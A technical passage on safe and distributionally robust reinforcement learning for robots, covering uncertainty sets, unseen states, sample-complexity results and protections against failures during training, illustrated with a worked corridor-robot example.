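After 10,000 runs, the first term on the right is about 0.006 and the second is 0.1, so a radius of 0.106 is enough. More runs can reduce only the first term.

Disagreement among learned models has the same limitation. If an engineer trains several networks on records from the old floor, they will come to agree about that floor, but their agreement gives no information about a polished one. Even within one environment, disagreement can be a bad measure of danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) used a simulated robot that could observe only part of its surroundings, and compared the disagreement among several learned models with the robot's true distance from obstacles. The correlation between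 disagreement and collision risk was below 0.15. In the situations that led to most collisions it was negative, because the models disagreed most in open areas. An engineer who used that disagreement to set the size of the shifts would make the largest ones where the robot had the most room.

The size therefore has to come from something other than the nominal data, such as engineering knowledge, logs from varied conditions or a staged deployment. Neither the RAMU paper nor the OTP paper tests any of these, so the case for each is based on reasoning rather than test results. The numbers below are invented.

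### Engineering knowledge

An engineer often knows roughly how much a part can vary. A supplier may guarantee a motor's torque to within 10%, or a maintenance manual may give the wear at which a bearing needs replacing. The engineer then has to translate this into a change in the next state. For the pole, a 25% tolerance in length became a change of −20% to +33% in acceleration. The same tolerance hardly changes the pole's angle within a single step, because the angle depends mostly on the speed the pole already has. A single percentage for all coordinates is therefore too small for the speed and larger than necessary for the angle.

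This translation uses an equation of motion, so it needs part of a simulator. It needs much less of one than training does, since a rough formula for one step may be enough. For effects with no simple formula, such as a soft object slipping in a gripper, the engineer has to guess again.

Like domain randomization, knowledge also covers only the changes that somebody thought of. RAMU and OTP avoid part of this problem because the engineer only has to estimate the rough size of the change, not identify its cause. But if a percentage shift cannot represent the cause, as with a delay, no size will be right.

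### Logs from varied conditions

A machine in use for a year has probably run in heat and cold, under different loads and at several stages of wear. If its log records these conditions, an engineer can measure how much the outcomes of the same action varied between them.

Suppose a robot made 100 fast runs in the corridor on each of eight days, and the daily share of runs that ended at the edge had a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Chance alone would give a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.0009. The observed variance is 0.05² = 0.0025, which leaves 0.0016 for real differences between days, or a standard deviation of 0.04. An uncertainty set that extends two standard deviations from the mean would include edge probabilities up to 0.1 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.18.

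The number of conditions limits this estimate. If the days are like independent draws from the same climate and workload, the chance that the next day is worse than all eight is 1 in 9. To bring this down to 1 in 20, the engineer needs 19 days. Ten thousand more runs on the same eight days would not change it. If nobody polished the floor during the year, the log contains no sign that the probability could be 0.2.

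Engineers can also use logs to partially check a trained policy. They set aside the records from one condition and use the robust cost critic's values to calculate the average future cost of the next states that actually followed each kind of state and action. The check passes if the worst-case average that the critic used is at least as high. If a wet day had an edge probability of 0.15, the average from the records would be 1.5. A total-variation set of size 0.1 gives a worst-case average of 2.0 and passes, while one of size 0.04 gives 1.4 and fails. If the worst-case average were at least as high for every state and every action the policy might take, the policy's true expected cost on a wet day could not exceed the critic's estimate.

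This works without running the policy, but only where the log contains the actions the policy would take. For example, if a cautious controller collected the log, it may contain no fast driving on wet days. An engineer who has logs varied enough to include such cases should also train on them, but then the training data no longer come from a single set of conditions.

### Staged deployment

The remaining option is to run the finished policy in the deployment environment under restrictions and measure its cost. The engineer could train one policy for each of several perturbation sizes, start with the most cautious, and move to a less cautious one as long as the measured cost stays well within the budget. This is much the same way that As and colleagues lowered SPiDR's penalty on their physical robots. The order assumes that policies trained with larger perturbations are safer, which was the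 pattern in RAMU's two-task sweep.

Each stage takes longer the closer the policy is to its cost limit. Suppose the limit on average cost per episode is 100 and the standard deviation is 50. If the policy's true average is 80, about 17 episodes are enough to be 95% confident that it is below the limit. If the true average is 95, it takes about 270. Policies near the limit often get the most reward, so the useful comparisons tend to be slow. Ruling out rare breakages takes longer still. After 300 episodes without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

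Restrictions make the early stages safer but less informative. Driving slowly in the new corridor provides little evidence of how often the robot would slip at speed. Measuring an edge probability of 0.2 directly takes perhaps 50 fast runs, about ten of which will end at the edge, with a penalty of 10 each. An engineer who can accept those accidents could train on the new floor from the start. Otherwise, the robot has to keep driving slowly, or the engineer has to choose the size without measuring the gap.

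## States that the training environment never shows

Even an uncertainty set of the right size gives little protection if the worst outcome never occurs in training. Suppose the robot in the corridor could also topple over, entering a third state, "fall", with a future cost of 100. On the nominal floor, going fast leads to the centre with probability 0.9, to the edge with probability 0.1, and never to a fall.

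As with the staircase, the worst case in a total-variation set of size 0.1 moves a probability of 0.1 from the centre to the costliest state, so the correct target is

0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 11

This calculation needs the cost of a fall, which a learner with records only from the nominal floor does not have. The highest-cost state in those records is the edge, so the learner moves the probability there and gets a target of 2, as it did before the fall was added. More runs on the same floor will not change this target.

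A KL set that just includes the polished floor also gives a worst case of 2. That value is correct for the set, since KL sets exclude states never seen in training, but the policy is no better protected against falls.

Lu and colleagues call this problem the "curse of support shift". A distribution's support is the set of outcomes with positive probability, and here the deployment environment has outcomes outside the training environment's support. They also use the term for states that are common in deployment but extremely hard to reach in training.

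### Why exploration cannot solve it

Lu and colleagues prove that, in general, no exploration strategy can find the missing states. Their proof uses two problems that differ only in a state the learner never visits.

Picture their two states as a robot standing up and a robot lying on the floor. Each step spent standing earns a reward of 1, and each step on the floor earns 0. An episode has three steps and starts with the robot standing. In the nominal environment, the robot stays standing whatever it does. If it were on the floor, it could try to get up by rolling left or right. One of these works with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. In problem A the better choice is left, and in problem B it is right. (The original proof allows a range of probabilities.)

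In the worst case within a total-variation set of size 0.1, the robot falls with probability 0.1 after the first step, and its chance of getting up drops by 0.1, to 0.7 with the better roll and 0.1 with the other. The worst-case total reward is 2.78 for a policy that picks the better roll and 2.72 for one that picks the other. The gap of 0.06 is the 0.1 chance of a fall times the 0.6 difference between the two rolls' chances of success.

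The robot never falls during training in problem A or problem B, so the training records are identical. The learner must therefore roll left with the same probability, x, in both problems. Its expected loss per episode is 0.06 × (1 − x) in problem A and 0.06 × x in problem B. These two losses average 0.03, so at least one of them is 0.03 or more.

The sum of these losses over all training episodes is the regret. It measures how far each policy falls short of the best robust policy in the worst case, not what the robot loses during training. In the example, the regret in the harder problem is at least 30 after 1,000 episodes and 30,000 after a million. By joining copies of the example into longer episodes, Lu and colleagues show that the regret can grow at least in proportion to

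σ × H × K

where σ is the size of the set, H the length of an episode and K the number of episodes. A successful learner would have a regret that grows more slowly than K, so that its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

The learner in this proof can fail even when it is given every reward, because it lacks information about which roll works. Including the penalty for a fall would correct the target in the corridor, but it would not teach the robot how to get up.

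The result hardly changes if the robot can fall in training but almost never does. Lu and colleagues consider a probability of 2^(−H), where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 50 steps, this is about one in 10^15. Every state is then possible in theory, but the learner would need a number of samples exponential in H to learn about the floor. Dong and colleagues claimed in 2022 that a learner can succeed whenever every transition has some chance of reaching every state. Lu and colleagues report an error in that proof and consider the result invalid.

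### Why a generative model or a broad log avoids the problem

With a generative model, the learner can sample what happens when a robot on the floor rolls left. Ten samples of each roll would identify the better one with over 99% probability. The learner can then calculate the worst case from the nominal probabilities, without samples from a disturbed environment.

A fixed log also works if it includes enough attempts to get up, but somebody must have recorded a fallen robot making them, perhaps after accidents with an older machine. A log from a robot that never fell contains no more information about getting up than the learner's own runs.

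An engineer can sometimes get the same information from a physical machine by starting episodes in different states. For example, a robot can practise getting up without first falling if someone lays it gently on the floor. This works if the engineer knows which state is missing and can create it safely, so it would not work for a vehicle skidding at high speed.

### Assuming that nothing can be earned in the worst state

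To make learning from a single environment possible, Lu and colleagues add an assumption called vanishing minimal value. Rewards cannot be negative, and there must be some state from which even the best policy earns a total of zero in the worst case. The learner can then assign the worst state a value of zero without visiting it, and has nothing to learn about how to act there. If a robot on the floor could never get up, the two problems above would have the same solution.

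Suppose a move leads with probability 0.9 to a state with a future reward of 10 and with probability 0.1 to one with a future reward of 4. With a set of size 0.1, the worst case moves a probability of 0.1 from the better state to the zero-value state:

0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.4

The nominal data supply everything except the final zero, which comes from the assumption.

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, OPROVI-TV, counts transitions to estimate the nominal model. It then calculates an upper and a lower bound on each action's worst-case value, with a wider gap for actions it has rarely tried, and takes the action with the highest upper bound. This encourages the learner to try actions that might turn out to be good. With S states and A actions, the number of episodes it needs grows with

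min(H, 1/σ) × H² × S × A / ε²

where ε is the allowed error. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and an error of 0.1, this is 2 million episodes at σ = 0.1 and 400,000 at σ = 0.5, leaving out constants and logarithms. Larger sets need fewer episodes because they make states more alike in value. If the worst case can send the robot to the zero-value state with probability σ at every step, a good starting state is worth at most about 1/σ more than a bad one.

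The simplest way to satisfy the assumption is to include a fail-state, which earns nothing and which the system never leaves. In Lu and colleagues' inventory example, a shop orders stock each period and pays for ordering, storage and unfilled orders. Once the backlog of unfilled orders passes a limit, the model moves the shop to a fail-state with the highest cost and a reward of zero. The researchers assign this worst value when they write the model, rather than learning from data what happens after that point.

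They acknowledge that the resulting uncertainty set is conservative. Suppose the shop has 20 items in stock, demand never exceeds 15, and the backlog limit is 10. Demand cannot push the shop past that limit in one period, but the total-variation set still allows a direct jump to the fail-state.

In the corridor, a similar step is to give the learner the cost of a fall, 100. The learner can then calculate the correct target of 11 for going fast. But the total-variation set also gives every other action a 0.1 chance of a fall. Even standing still has a target of at least 0.1 × 100 = 10, ten times the safety budget of 1.0, so no policy is acceptable. Reducing σ to 0.01 would bring standing still within budget, but the set would then cover edge probabilities only up to 0.11, below the polished floor's 0.2. The engineer therefore needs to know both the cost of a fall and how likely one might become,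 and needs a set with separate limits for falls and slips.

### Leaving unseen states out of the set

An engineer can also choose an uncertainty set that contains no unseen states, for example by limiting each outcome to at most m times its nominal probability. Outcomes with zero nominal probability, such as falls, then remain impossible. Lu and colleagues show that their algorithm can also solve this version for discounted rewards, but their proof requires m to be at most 1/γ. Like the similar condition for neural-network critics, this limit is too tight to cover the polished floor at any usual value of γ.

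Chi-squared and KL sets exclude unseen states too. In *ORVIT* (2025), the retitled version of their paper on online settings, Ghosh and colleagues use these sets and present their method as free of structural assumptions. Like OPROVI-TV, it counts transitions and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. For chi-squared sets, they state that the number of steps needed grows with

H⁵ × (1 + σ) × S × A / ε²

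and that no algorithm could do better except for logarithmic factors.

The KL result assumes that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, and the number of samples required grows as that minimum shrinks. It also grows with exp(2H²), which is about 66 million for a 3-step episode and 7 × 10^86 for a 10-step one. The KL bound is therefore of little use for estimating how much data a practical task would need.

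Ghosh and colleagues also say that rarely visited states do not cause problems for chi-squared and KL sets. A simple example casts doubt on this. A robot starts at the top of a slope with 20 stages. At each stage, whatever the robot does, it slips to the next with probability 0.5 and otherwise reaches safe ground, where it earns 1 per step for the rest of the episode. At the bottom, one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to no reward.

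A chi-squared set of size 1 allows the chance of slipping to rise from 0.5 to 1, because

0.5 × (1/0.5 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0/0.5 − 1)² = 1

In the worst case, the robot always reaches the bottom, and its whole reward depends on the action it picks there. In training, it reaches the bottom only about once in a million episodes, so after 100,000 episodes there is a 91% chance that it has never been there. Each extra stage doubles the number of episodes needed, while the chi-squared formula grows much more slowly. For long slopes, the stated bound can therefore hold only if its omitted constants grow exponentially with episode length.

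Ghosh and colleagues tested their method on a betting game and a grid with slippery ice. Over ten runs, it had lower regret than both a non-robust algorithm and an earlier robust one. Both problems are small and standard, so the results do not settle what happens when an important state is almost unreachable.

### Assuming that training visits the important states

He, Liu and colleagues, in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), measure how rare states are with the supremal visitation ratio. This is how often the learner would visit a state under the worst-case model, divided by how often it does in the nominal environment. On the slope, the ratio is about a million for the bottom state, and it is infinite for a fall that can never happen in training.

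He and colleagues construct hard problems to show that efficient learning requires a moderate ratio. They prove that regret must grow at least as fast as √(C × K), where C is the ratio. A learner therefore needs about 100 times as many episodes to reach the same accuracy when the ratio is 100 times as large. This agrees with the slope example and is hard to reconcile with a result that needs no such condition. Ghosh and colleagues object that an engineer cannot know the ratio beforehand, which is a fair criticism of the assumption's usefulness but does not make the condition unnecessary.

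Some earlier work assumes instead that the learner already has an exploratory policy, which visits all the relevant states and actions often enough. Lu and colleagues cite Wang and Zou's robust Q-learning as an example. No such policy exists for the robot that cannot fall in training. Where one does exist, it has to keep visiting dangerous states, so making exploration more cautious makes the assumption less realistic.

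In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Liu, Wang and Xu (2026) assume that the nominal and disturbed transition models are both linear in a set of d features, so the amount of data needed can depend on d instead of the number of states. Their algorithm, We-DRIVE-U, improves on one by Liu and Xu, who assumed a fail-state.

The table compares how regret grows over K episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as K increases. The rate for He and colleagues is the one Ghosh and colleagues report.

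| Source | Uncertainty set | Main assumption | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Total variation | The worst state has a value of zero | √(min(H, 1/σ) × H² × S × A × K) |
| He and colleagues | Total variation | The visitation ratio C is moderate | √(C × H⁴ × S³ × A × K) |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Chi-squared | None stated | √(H⁴ × (1 + σ) × S × A × K) |
| Ghosh and colleagues | KL | Every possible transition has probability of at least P | √(H⁴ × exp(2H²) × S × A × K / (P × σ²)) |
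| Liu and colleagues | Disturbed linear models | Dynamics are linear in d features | d × H × min(H, 1/σ) × √K |

All five regrets grow with √K, so a hundred times as many episodes reduce the average loss per episode to a tenth. Comparing the formulas does not show which method is better, because σ measures a different kind of change in each type of set.

### Permission to visit disturbed environments

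In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, Gai and Shi (2026) call learning from the nominal environment alone "inherently ill-posed", citing Lu and colleagues' result. They study several learners acting in the same environment and let them practise in disturbed environments from the uncertainty set.

At each step, the learner supplies its current estimate of each state's value. The environment then draws the next state from the model in the set that gives the lowest average value. The learner does not know the true worst case, so it uses deliberately low estimates that become more accurate over time. To learn what happens at step h, it takes the first h − 1 steps in the disturbed environment and step h in the nominal one, so it collects nominal data in the states that a worst-case environment would lead to.

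This removes the difficulty in the robot example. The disturbed environment knocks the robot over in about one in ten episodes, and the robot then tries to get up under nominal conditions. After a few hundred episodes, it would almost certainly have learned which roll works better.

With a finite number of states, the regret of Gai and Shi's algorithm grows with H² × S × (largest number of actions for any one learner)² × √K. They compare this with a 2025 result by Zheng and Lin, who use only the nominal environment and assume the worst value is zero. In that result, the regret grows with the product of all the learners' numbers of actions. With five learners that have four actions each, the actions contribute a factor of 16 in Gai and Shi's result and 1,024 in Zheng and Lin's.

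Gai and Shi argue that their form of access is realistic, citing robot and self-driving projects in which engineers configure the training environment to expose a policy's weaknesses. This is reasonable in a simulator, but with a single physical robot, someone would have to knock it over on purpose, which is the kind of adversarial intervention that single-environment methods are meant to avoid. Such a disturbance is also harder to arrange than replacing the robot's actions, because it has to produce outcomes that none of the robot's own actions can cause.

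### What a neural critic does with an unseen state

The algorithms in the table have proofs for finite sets of states or linear dynamics. *Online Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) extends online robust learning to a broader class of value estimates. But Lu and colleagues' result applies to any learning algorithm, so changing the value estimate does not avoid it.

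RAMU and OTP reach some unseen states, but the critic may underestimate the cost there, as the joint limit example showed. Suppose the robot has never been more than 50 centimetres from the corridor's centre line, and a virtual transition puts it at 58. In a building where the floor continues at that point, the future cost is still about 10, but in one with a drop at 55 centimetres, it is 100.

The training records from the two buildings are identical, so the same program with the same random seed produces the same critic for both. Its estimate at 58 centimetres must be badly wrong in at least one building. A larger network or another million records from the first 50 centimetres would not change this.

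Assuming that costs change smoothly can limit the error, but nominal data cannot confirm that assumption. If the recorded cost rises steadily from 0 at the centre to 10 at 50 centimetres, the same slope predicts 11.6 at 58 centimetres. That prediction is reasonable if the floor continues, but far too low if there is a drop.

An engineer who knows about the drop can correct the critic by setting the future cost to 100 whenever a virtual transition ends more than 55 centimetres from the centre line. With RAMU's settings, a slip of 50 centimetres becomes a movement of between 40 and 60, and a quarter of the possible shifts end beyond the drop. RAMU's risk measure gives this worst quarter about 53% of the weight. If the other shifts have a future cost of 10, the target for a recorded slip is

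0.53 × 100 + 0.47 × 10 ≈ 58

One fast run in ten ends in a slip. If the other nine still have no future cost, the overall target for going fast rises from about 1.0 to 5.8, and the learner rejects that option. The robot can learn this without approaching the drop.

The correction works only if virtual transitions reach the hazard. If the drop began at 65 centimetres, none would reach it, and the correction would have no effect. The engineer could then add a virtual fall with a chosen probability. At a probability of 1%, a fall with a cost of 100 would add about 1.0 to the target. The engineer has to supply both the probability and the cost, since the nominal records contain no information about either.

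When the robot can recover from a hazard, it needs to know how to recover as well as what penalty the hazard carries. Knowing how to recover requires practice in the missing state, records from another machine, or a recovery routine that somebody has designed.

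## Staying safe while the data are being collected

Practising near a hazard can damage a machine long before training produces a finished policy. An engineer therefore needs two kinds of safety. Let π_n be the policy the robot runs in training episode n, p the nominal transition model and q the transition model in deployment. Then

- safety during learning means C(π_n, p) ≤ B in every training episode n;
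- safety after deployment means C(π, q) ≤ B for the finished policy π.

A method can be safe during training or produce a safe policy without doing both. In the RAMU and OTP benchmark, ordinary safe learning usually stayed within the safety budget during training, but its policies often exceeded it in altered environments. Adversarial training on the four-legged tasks produced safe policies but incurred high safety costs during training.

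RAMU and OTP are meant to make policies safe after deployment. Queeney and colleagues write that they do not directly consider safe exploration, which means keeping to the constraints while learning. They suggest combining OTP with methods that correct dangerous actions.

### Why constrained algorithms overspend early

A new cost critic has no information about danger, and if its first estimates are close to zero, every action appears to be within budget. In the corridor, the robot makes ten fast runs on average before it first slips to the edge. Even that slip does not correct the estimate for going fast, because the target uses the critic's own value for the edge, which is still near zero. The critic has to learn the cost of what happens at the edge and then pass it back to the decision to go fast.

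The penalty on cost also takes time to build up. Suppose going fast earns 2 more reward per episode than going slowly but has a cost of 4, while going slowly has no cost. The budget is 3 per episode. The penalty outweighs the extra reward once its weight λ exceeds 0.5. If λ starts at 0 and rises after each episode by 0.01 times the amount over budget, the robot stays over budget for 50 episodes, even with a perfect cost critic.

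*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports significant safety violations during training with a method that adjusts λ this way. Two other constrained algorithms stayed safe on the same tasks, so the update rule matters. With one of them, RL-SGF, violations stayed below 0.4% with 10 episodes per update and disappeared with 400. An update rule that keeps training safe presumably needs to start from a safe policy.

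Without any constraint, the harm can be much greater. In a simulated driving task from *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), an ordinary learner spent about 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe. Methods that trained inside a learned model of the task had no unsafe steps during training, because the car never moved. That count excludes any unsafe driving in the data used to build the model.

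### Protections and what they presuppose

A learner needs some source of knowledge about harm other than causing it. The main protections differ in what they need beforehand.

| Protection | How it works | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned safety critic | Rejects actions with a high estimated future cost | Examples of harm, or a way to simulate it |
| Recovery policy | Takes over near danger and steers back | A controller that works from there, and a rule for when to switch |
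| Shield | Blocks actions that a prior calculation rules out | A list of unsafe states, and knowledge of the relevant transition probabilities |
| Guide policy | Takes over from the learner after trouble starts | A controlled environment where violations do no harm |
| Model-based safe exploration | Runs only policies that are safe under every plausible model | A safe starting policy, and a model with reliable error estimates |

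A safety critic can let unsafe actions through when its estimates are wrong. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared two filters on simulated tasks. One checked each action by running the system forward and allowed no violations. The other used a learned value estimate and allowed some, though far fewer than the baselines. The first filter requires a model or a simulator, so an engineer without either is left with the less reliable one. *FAITH* (2026) also trains a safety critic without a model. When the critic finds no safe action, the filter tries to minimize the predicted peak harm. *FAITH* acknowledges that learning errors rule out a formal guarantee.

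*SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a recovery controller to reduce falls during training, but the controller does not always prevent a fall, and an engineer has to design the safe region by hand. All the falls in its experiments were simulated.

Guide policies are trained where mistakes do little harm. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) first train a guide with no task to perform. It earns a bonus for moving around, since otherwise it could satisfy the safety constraint by standing still. A new learner, the student, then practises the real task. The student acts until the first safety violation in an episode, and the guide controls the rest of that episode. While the student exceeds its limit on violations, training also rewards it for imitating the guide. Switching to the guide limits the harm an episode can do, but the method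 is unsuitable where the first violation could destroy the machine.

A simulator can also supply a safer set of actions. *SLAC* (2025) learns such a set in simulation, penalizing large or abrupt commands, collisions and excessive force, before the real robot starts to learn.

### Exploring with a model of the machine

Model-based methods are designed to identify safe new policies before they are run. In *ActSafe* (2024), As, Sukhija and colleagues start from a set of policies already known to be safe. The learner fits a model of the dynamics and estimates the model's error. It adds a policy to the safe set once the policy meets the safety constraint under every model consistent with the data. It first runs the safe policies for which the model's predictions are most uncertain, and only then concentrates on reward. The early runs are chosen this way because they do most to enlarge the safe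 set.

On two simulated tasks with a pendulum and a cart, ActSafe never violated the safety constraints during learning. A version that used the average model without allowing for its errors was unsafe. Because of its caution, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the unsafe alternatives.

In the tests with camera images, ActSafe began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which safety did not count, because a neural network with random initial weights cannot support a safety calculation. The warm-up was less than 5% of all the data, but at 15 steps per second it would be 3.7 hours of unprotected motion on a physical robot. After the warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods.

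*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which replaces the warm-up with a conservative "prior policy" that is safe from the start. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the action and then follows the prior policy. If the total reaches the budget, the robot switches to the prior policy.

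For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has used 4. The program estimates the remaining cost at 5 and adds a margin of 2 because its models' predictions differ. The total of 11 exceeds the budget, so the robot follows the prior policy. Once more data reduce the margin to 0.5, the total is 9.5 and the robot may try the action.

The learner does most of its practice inside the learned model. A practice run ends when the prior policy would have to step in, and the learner then receives only the reward the prior policy would be expected to earn. This encourages the learner to look for better behavior that stays within the budget.

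Wendl and colleagues prove that every training episode with SOOPER meets the constraint with high probability. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with known limits on how fast they change, reliable error estimates, and a prior policy that is safe under every model considered plausible at the outset. They mention RAMU and SPiDR as possible sources of such a policy. An engineer could therefore use a robust method to produce a cautious first policy, then use SOOPER to improve it on the machine.

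### Violations on physical robots

Studies on physical robots rarely count failures during learning. The clearest count comes from Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025), in *CHEQ-ing the Box*, who trained a robot arm to polish a curved, 3D-printed workpiece. Their method, CHEQ, mixes the learner's action with that of a simple controller:

action = (1 − w) × controller's action + w × learner's action

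The program trains several critics and, when they disagree, lowers w, the learned policy's share of each action. The arm trained for eight hours, or 250,000 steps, and failed five times by breaking a limit on force, speed, position or orientation, which ends the episode. The mixture of learned policy and simple controller outperformed the controller alone after 6,500 steps. The value of w settled at about 0.2, so the controller still supplied most of each action.

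In simulation, CHEQ failed 56 times, while ordinary learning without limits failed more than 6,000 times. That is roughly a hundredfold reduction, although the paper calls it three orders of magnitude. The five physical failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If failures occur independently, the expected number in eight hours could plausibly be from 2 to 12.

Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator based on simple equations of motion. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the prior policy. The average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, although an average does not show how many times the car hit something.

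Other experiments on physical robots tested policies after training. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) tested successive versions of an air hockey policy with and without a layer that converts its commands into safe joint movements. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) measured how often a robot hand dropped objects while turning them to 4,800 target positions.

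| Source | Robot | Stage | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramer and colleagues | Polishing arm, 8 hours | Learning | 5 failures |
| Wendl and colleagues | Race car, 5 repetitions | Learning | Average cost within the limit |
| *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* | Air hockey arm | Tests of trained versions | Violations only without the safety layer |
| *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* | Hand, 13.3 hours | Tests after training | Weakest result: wineglass drops fell from 51 to 40 |
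| *FAITH* | Humanoid | Demonstration | No safety statistics |

The filter also made the hand less successful. When the policy received the object's exact state, the share of goals reached at least approximately fell from 95.2% to 91.5%, and the share reached precisely fell from 75.6% to 67.2%. Keeping a protection on after training can therefore reduce performance for as long as the robot runs.

### When the dynamics are wrong

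A protection built for one environment may fail in another, just as a policy may. For example, the filter helped least with the wineglass, which the paper attributes to the difference between simulated and real camera images of the glass.

Zubia and colleagues trained some guides with disturbed actions to make them more robust, then tested their guides under 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value. In the simplest environment, the highest average cost under any combination was 805 for a guide trained without disturbances and 3.2 for one trained with random noise at a strength of 0.29. In the most crowded environment, noise of the same strength raised the highest average cost from 537 to 859. These figures come from one batch of guides, so they do not establish which strength is best.

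A guide that is safe itself may still protect its student poorly. The noise-trained guide whose worst cost was 3.2 protected its student very poorly under some combinations. In another environment, a robust guide allowed almost no excess cost from the start of the student's training, even with high mass and low friction. All these tests took place in simulation.

SOOPER tolerates some error in the simulator used to train its prior policy, as long as that policy is safe on the real system. In five simulated tasks where the prior policy was trained under different dynamics, SOOPER met the constraints throughout learning. The methods it was compared with started from the same policies but did not stay safe on every task.

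Shields can account for uncertain dynamics. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. Their shield permits only choices that keep the worst-case probability of breaking a safety rule below a set limit. It also tracks how much of the permitted risk remains, so a risky choice early in an episode reduces the risk allowed later.

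Suppose a rule limits the probability of reaching the corridor's edge to 0.15, and 10 of 100 recorded fast runs ended there. The best estimate of the probability is 0.1, so a shield based on that estimate allows going fast. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use a 95% interval, which runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. Its upper end exceeds the limit, so their shield blocks going fast. If 100 of 1,000 runs ended there, the interval would narrow to between 0.08 and 0.12, and their shield would allow it.

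The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pac-Man. The robust shields met the required safety level, while shields based on single estimates often failed to meet it with small or moderate samples. With too little data, the robust intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit.

This shield guards only against estimation error, and its interval after 1,000 runs does not include the polished floor. The theory also covers a wider interval, but the engineer would have to choose it.

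The data are also hard to obtain on a physical machine. The experiments used a simulator to sample every action in every state, up to 20,000 times each. On a real robot, building the shield would require carrying out the dangerous actions it is meant to forbid. No number of samples can prove that an unseen event is impossible. After 1,000 fast runs without a fall, the interval for the probability of a fall still extends to about 0.4%. To rule falls out, the engineer needs to know which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have.

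### The conflict between caution and coverage

A robust cost critic needs records of danger, and careful data collection produces fewer of them. In the corridor, 1,000 fast runs contain about 100 slips. If a shield allows only 20 fast runs, they will contain about two slips, with a 12% chance of none.

Suppose the data contain no slips, and the critic has no record of the edge from any other source. It then estimates zero future cost everywhere, so with a total-variation set of size 0.1 the robust target for going fast is also zero, rather than the 2.0 that slips in the data would give. RAMU and OTP have the same problem, because altered copies of uneventful runs stay near the centre of the corridor. A shield that works perfectly during training can therefore leave a policy that is unsafe without the shield.

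This conclusion follows from how the targets are computed. Queeney and colleagues propose combining OTP with protections during exploration, but their benchmark does not test how that would affect the robust critic.

Cramer and colleagues measured a related effect by giving an ordinary learner strict limits on force, speed and position, and ending each episode when it broke one. In its first 300,000 simulated steps, the learner covered less than half the length of the polishing path, and it never learned the task properly. CHEQ covered the whole path under the same limits because a simple controller guided it. A controller can thus restore coverage of the task without taking the learner into the dangerous states around it.

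Too much caution can increase the total harm. Zubia and colleagues point out that a guide that does nothing is safe in many environments but teaches the student nothing. A guide that explores more and takes some risks may lead to less total harm by the time the student has learned the task.

Taking random risks is a poor way to gather information, however. ActSafe explored the pendulum's states well without crossing the safety boundary. On a harder version of the cart task, a learner that took random, unsafe actions still failed to collect enough useful data for a good model. Directed exploration near the boundary can therefore reveal more about the dynamics than random exploration that crosses it, although it provides no data from beyond it.

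### Supplying the missing experience

Logs from earlier operation are one source of information about danger. Wendl and colleagues used a log of 2 million simulated transitions to train a conservative policy for a navigation task, and SOOPER then improved the policy without violating the constraint. A physical robot running at 15 steps per second would need 37 hours to record that many transitions. Such a log helps a robust critic only if it includes the costly states.

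Human demonstrations are less helpful if they show only correct behaviour. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot policy trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations still committed violations in 52.6% of its episodes in a simulated benchmark. In the air hockey study, the policy without a safety layer heavily violated the constraints despite safe expert demonstrations, and its violations increased as training continued. The demonstrations contained no examples of unsafe movements or their consequences.

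Demonstrations of recovery would fill part of this gap. A person could place the robot at the edge of the corridor and steer it back to the centre, which would give the critic records that begin in a dangerous state. But if all the demonstrations succeed, the critic may rate the edge as harmless. To learn how dangerous the edge is, the critic also needs records of the robot trying to recover under its own policy, or a penalty that the engineer supplies.

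An engineer who knows where the hazards are can also specify the cost function directly, as with the drop beside the corridor. ActSafe's theory assumes a cost function known in this way. *CarryOn* uses geometric checks to keep a moving robot away from obstacles. With the original version of the policy, these checks reduced the share of episodes with violations from 71.1% to 22.7%. The share that completed the task without a violation rose only from 6.7% to 14.6%, so many of the episodes without violations still failed to complete the task.

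A hazard function doesn't describe the dynamics. A wheeled robot driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second needs 34 centimetres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.6, and 68 if it is 0.3. A shield that has the wall's exact position but uses the higher coefficient would let the robot brake too late on a polished floor. To keep the stopping distance at 34 centimetres with the lower friction, the shield has to limit the robot's speed near the wall to 1.4 metres per second. The engineer can calculate this limit without causing a collision, but needs a lower bound on the friction in deployment, and earlier runs on a different floor can't provide one.
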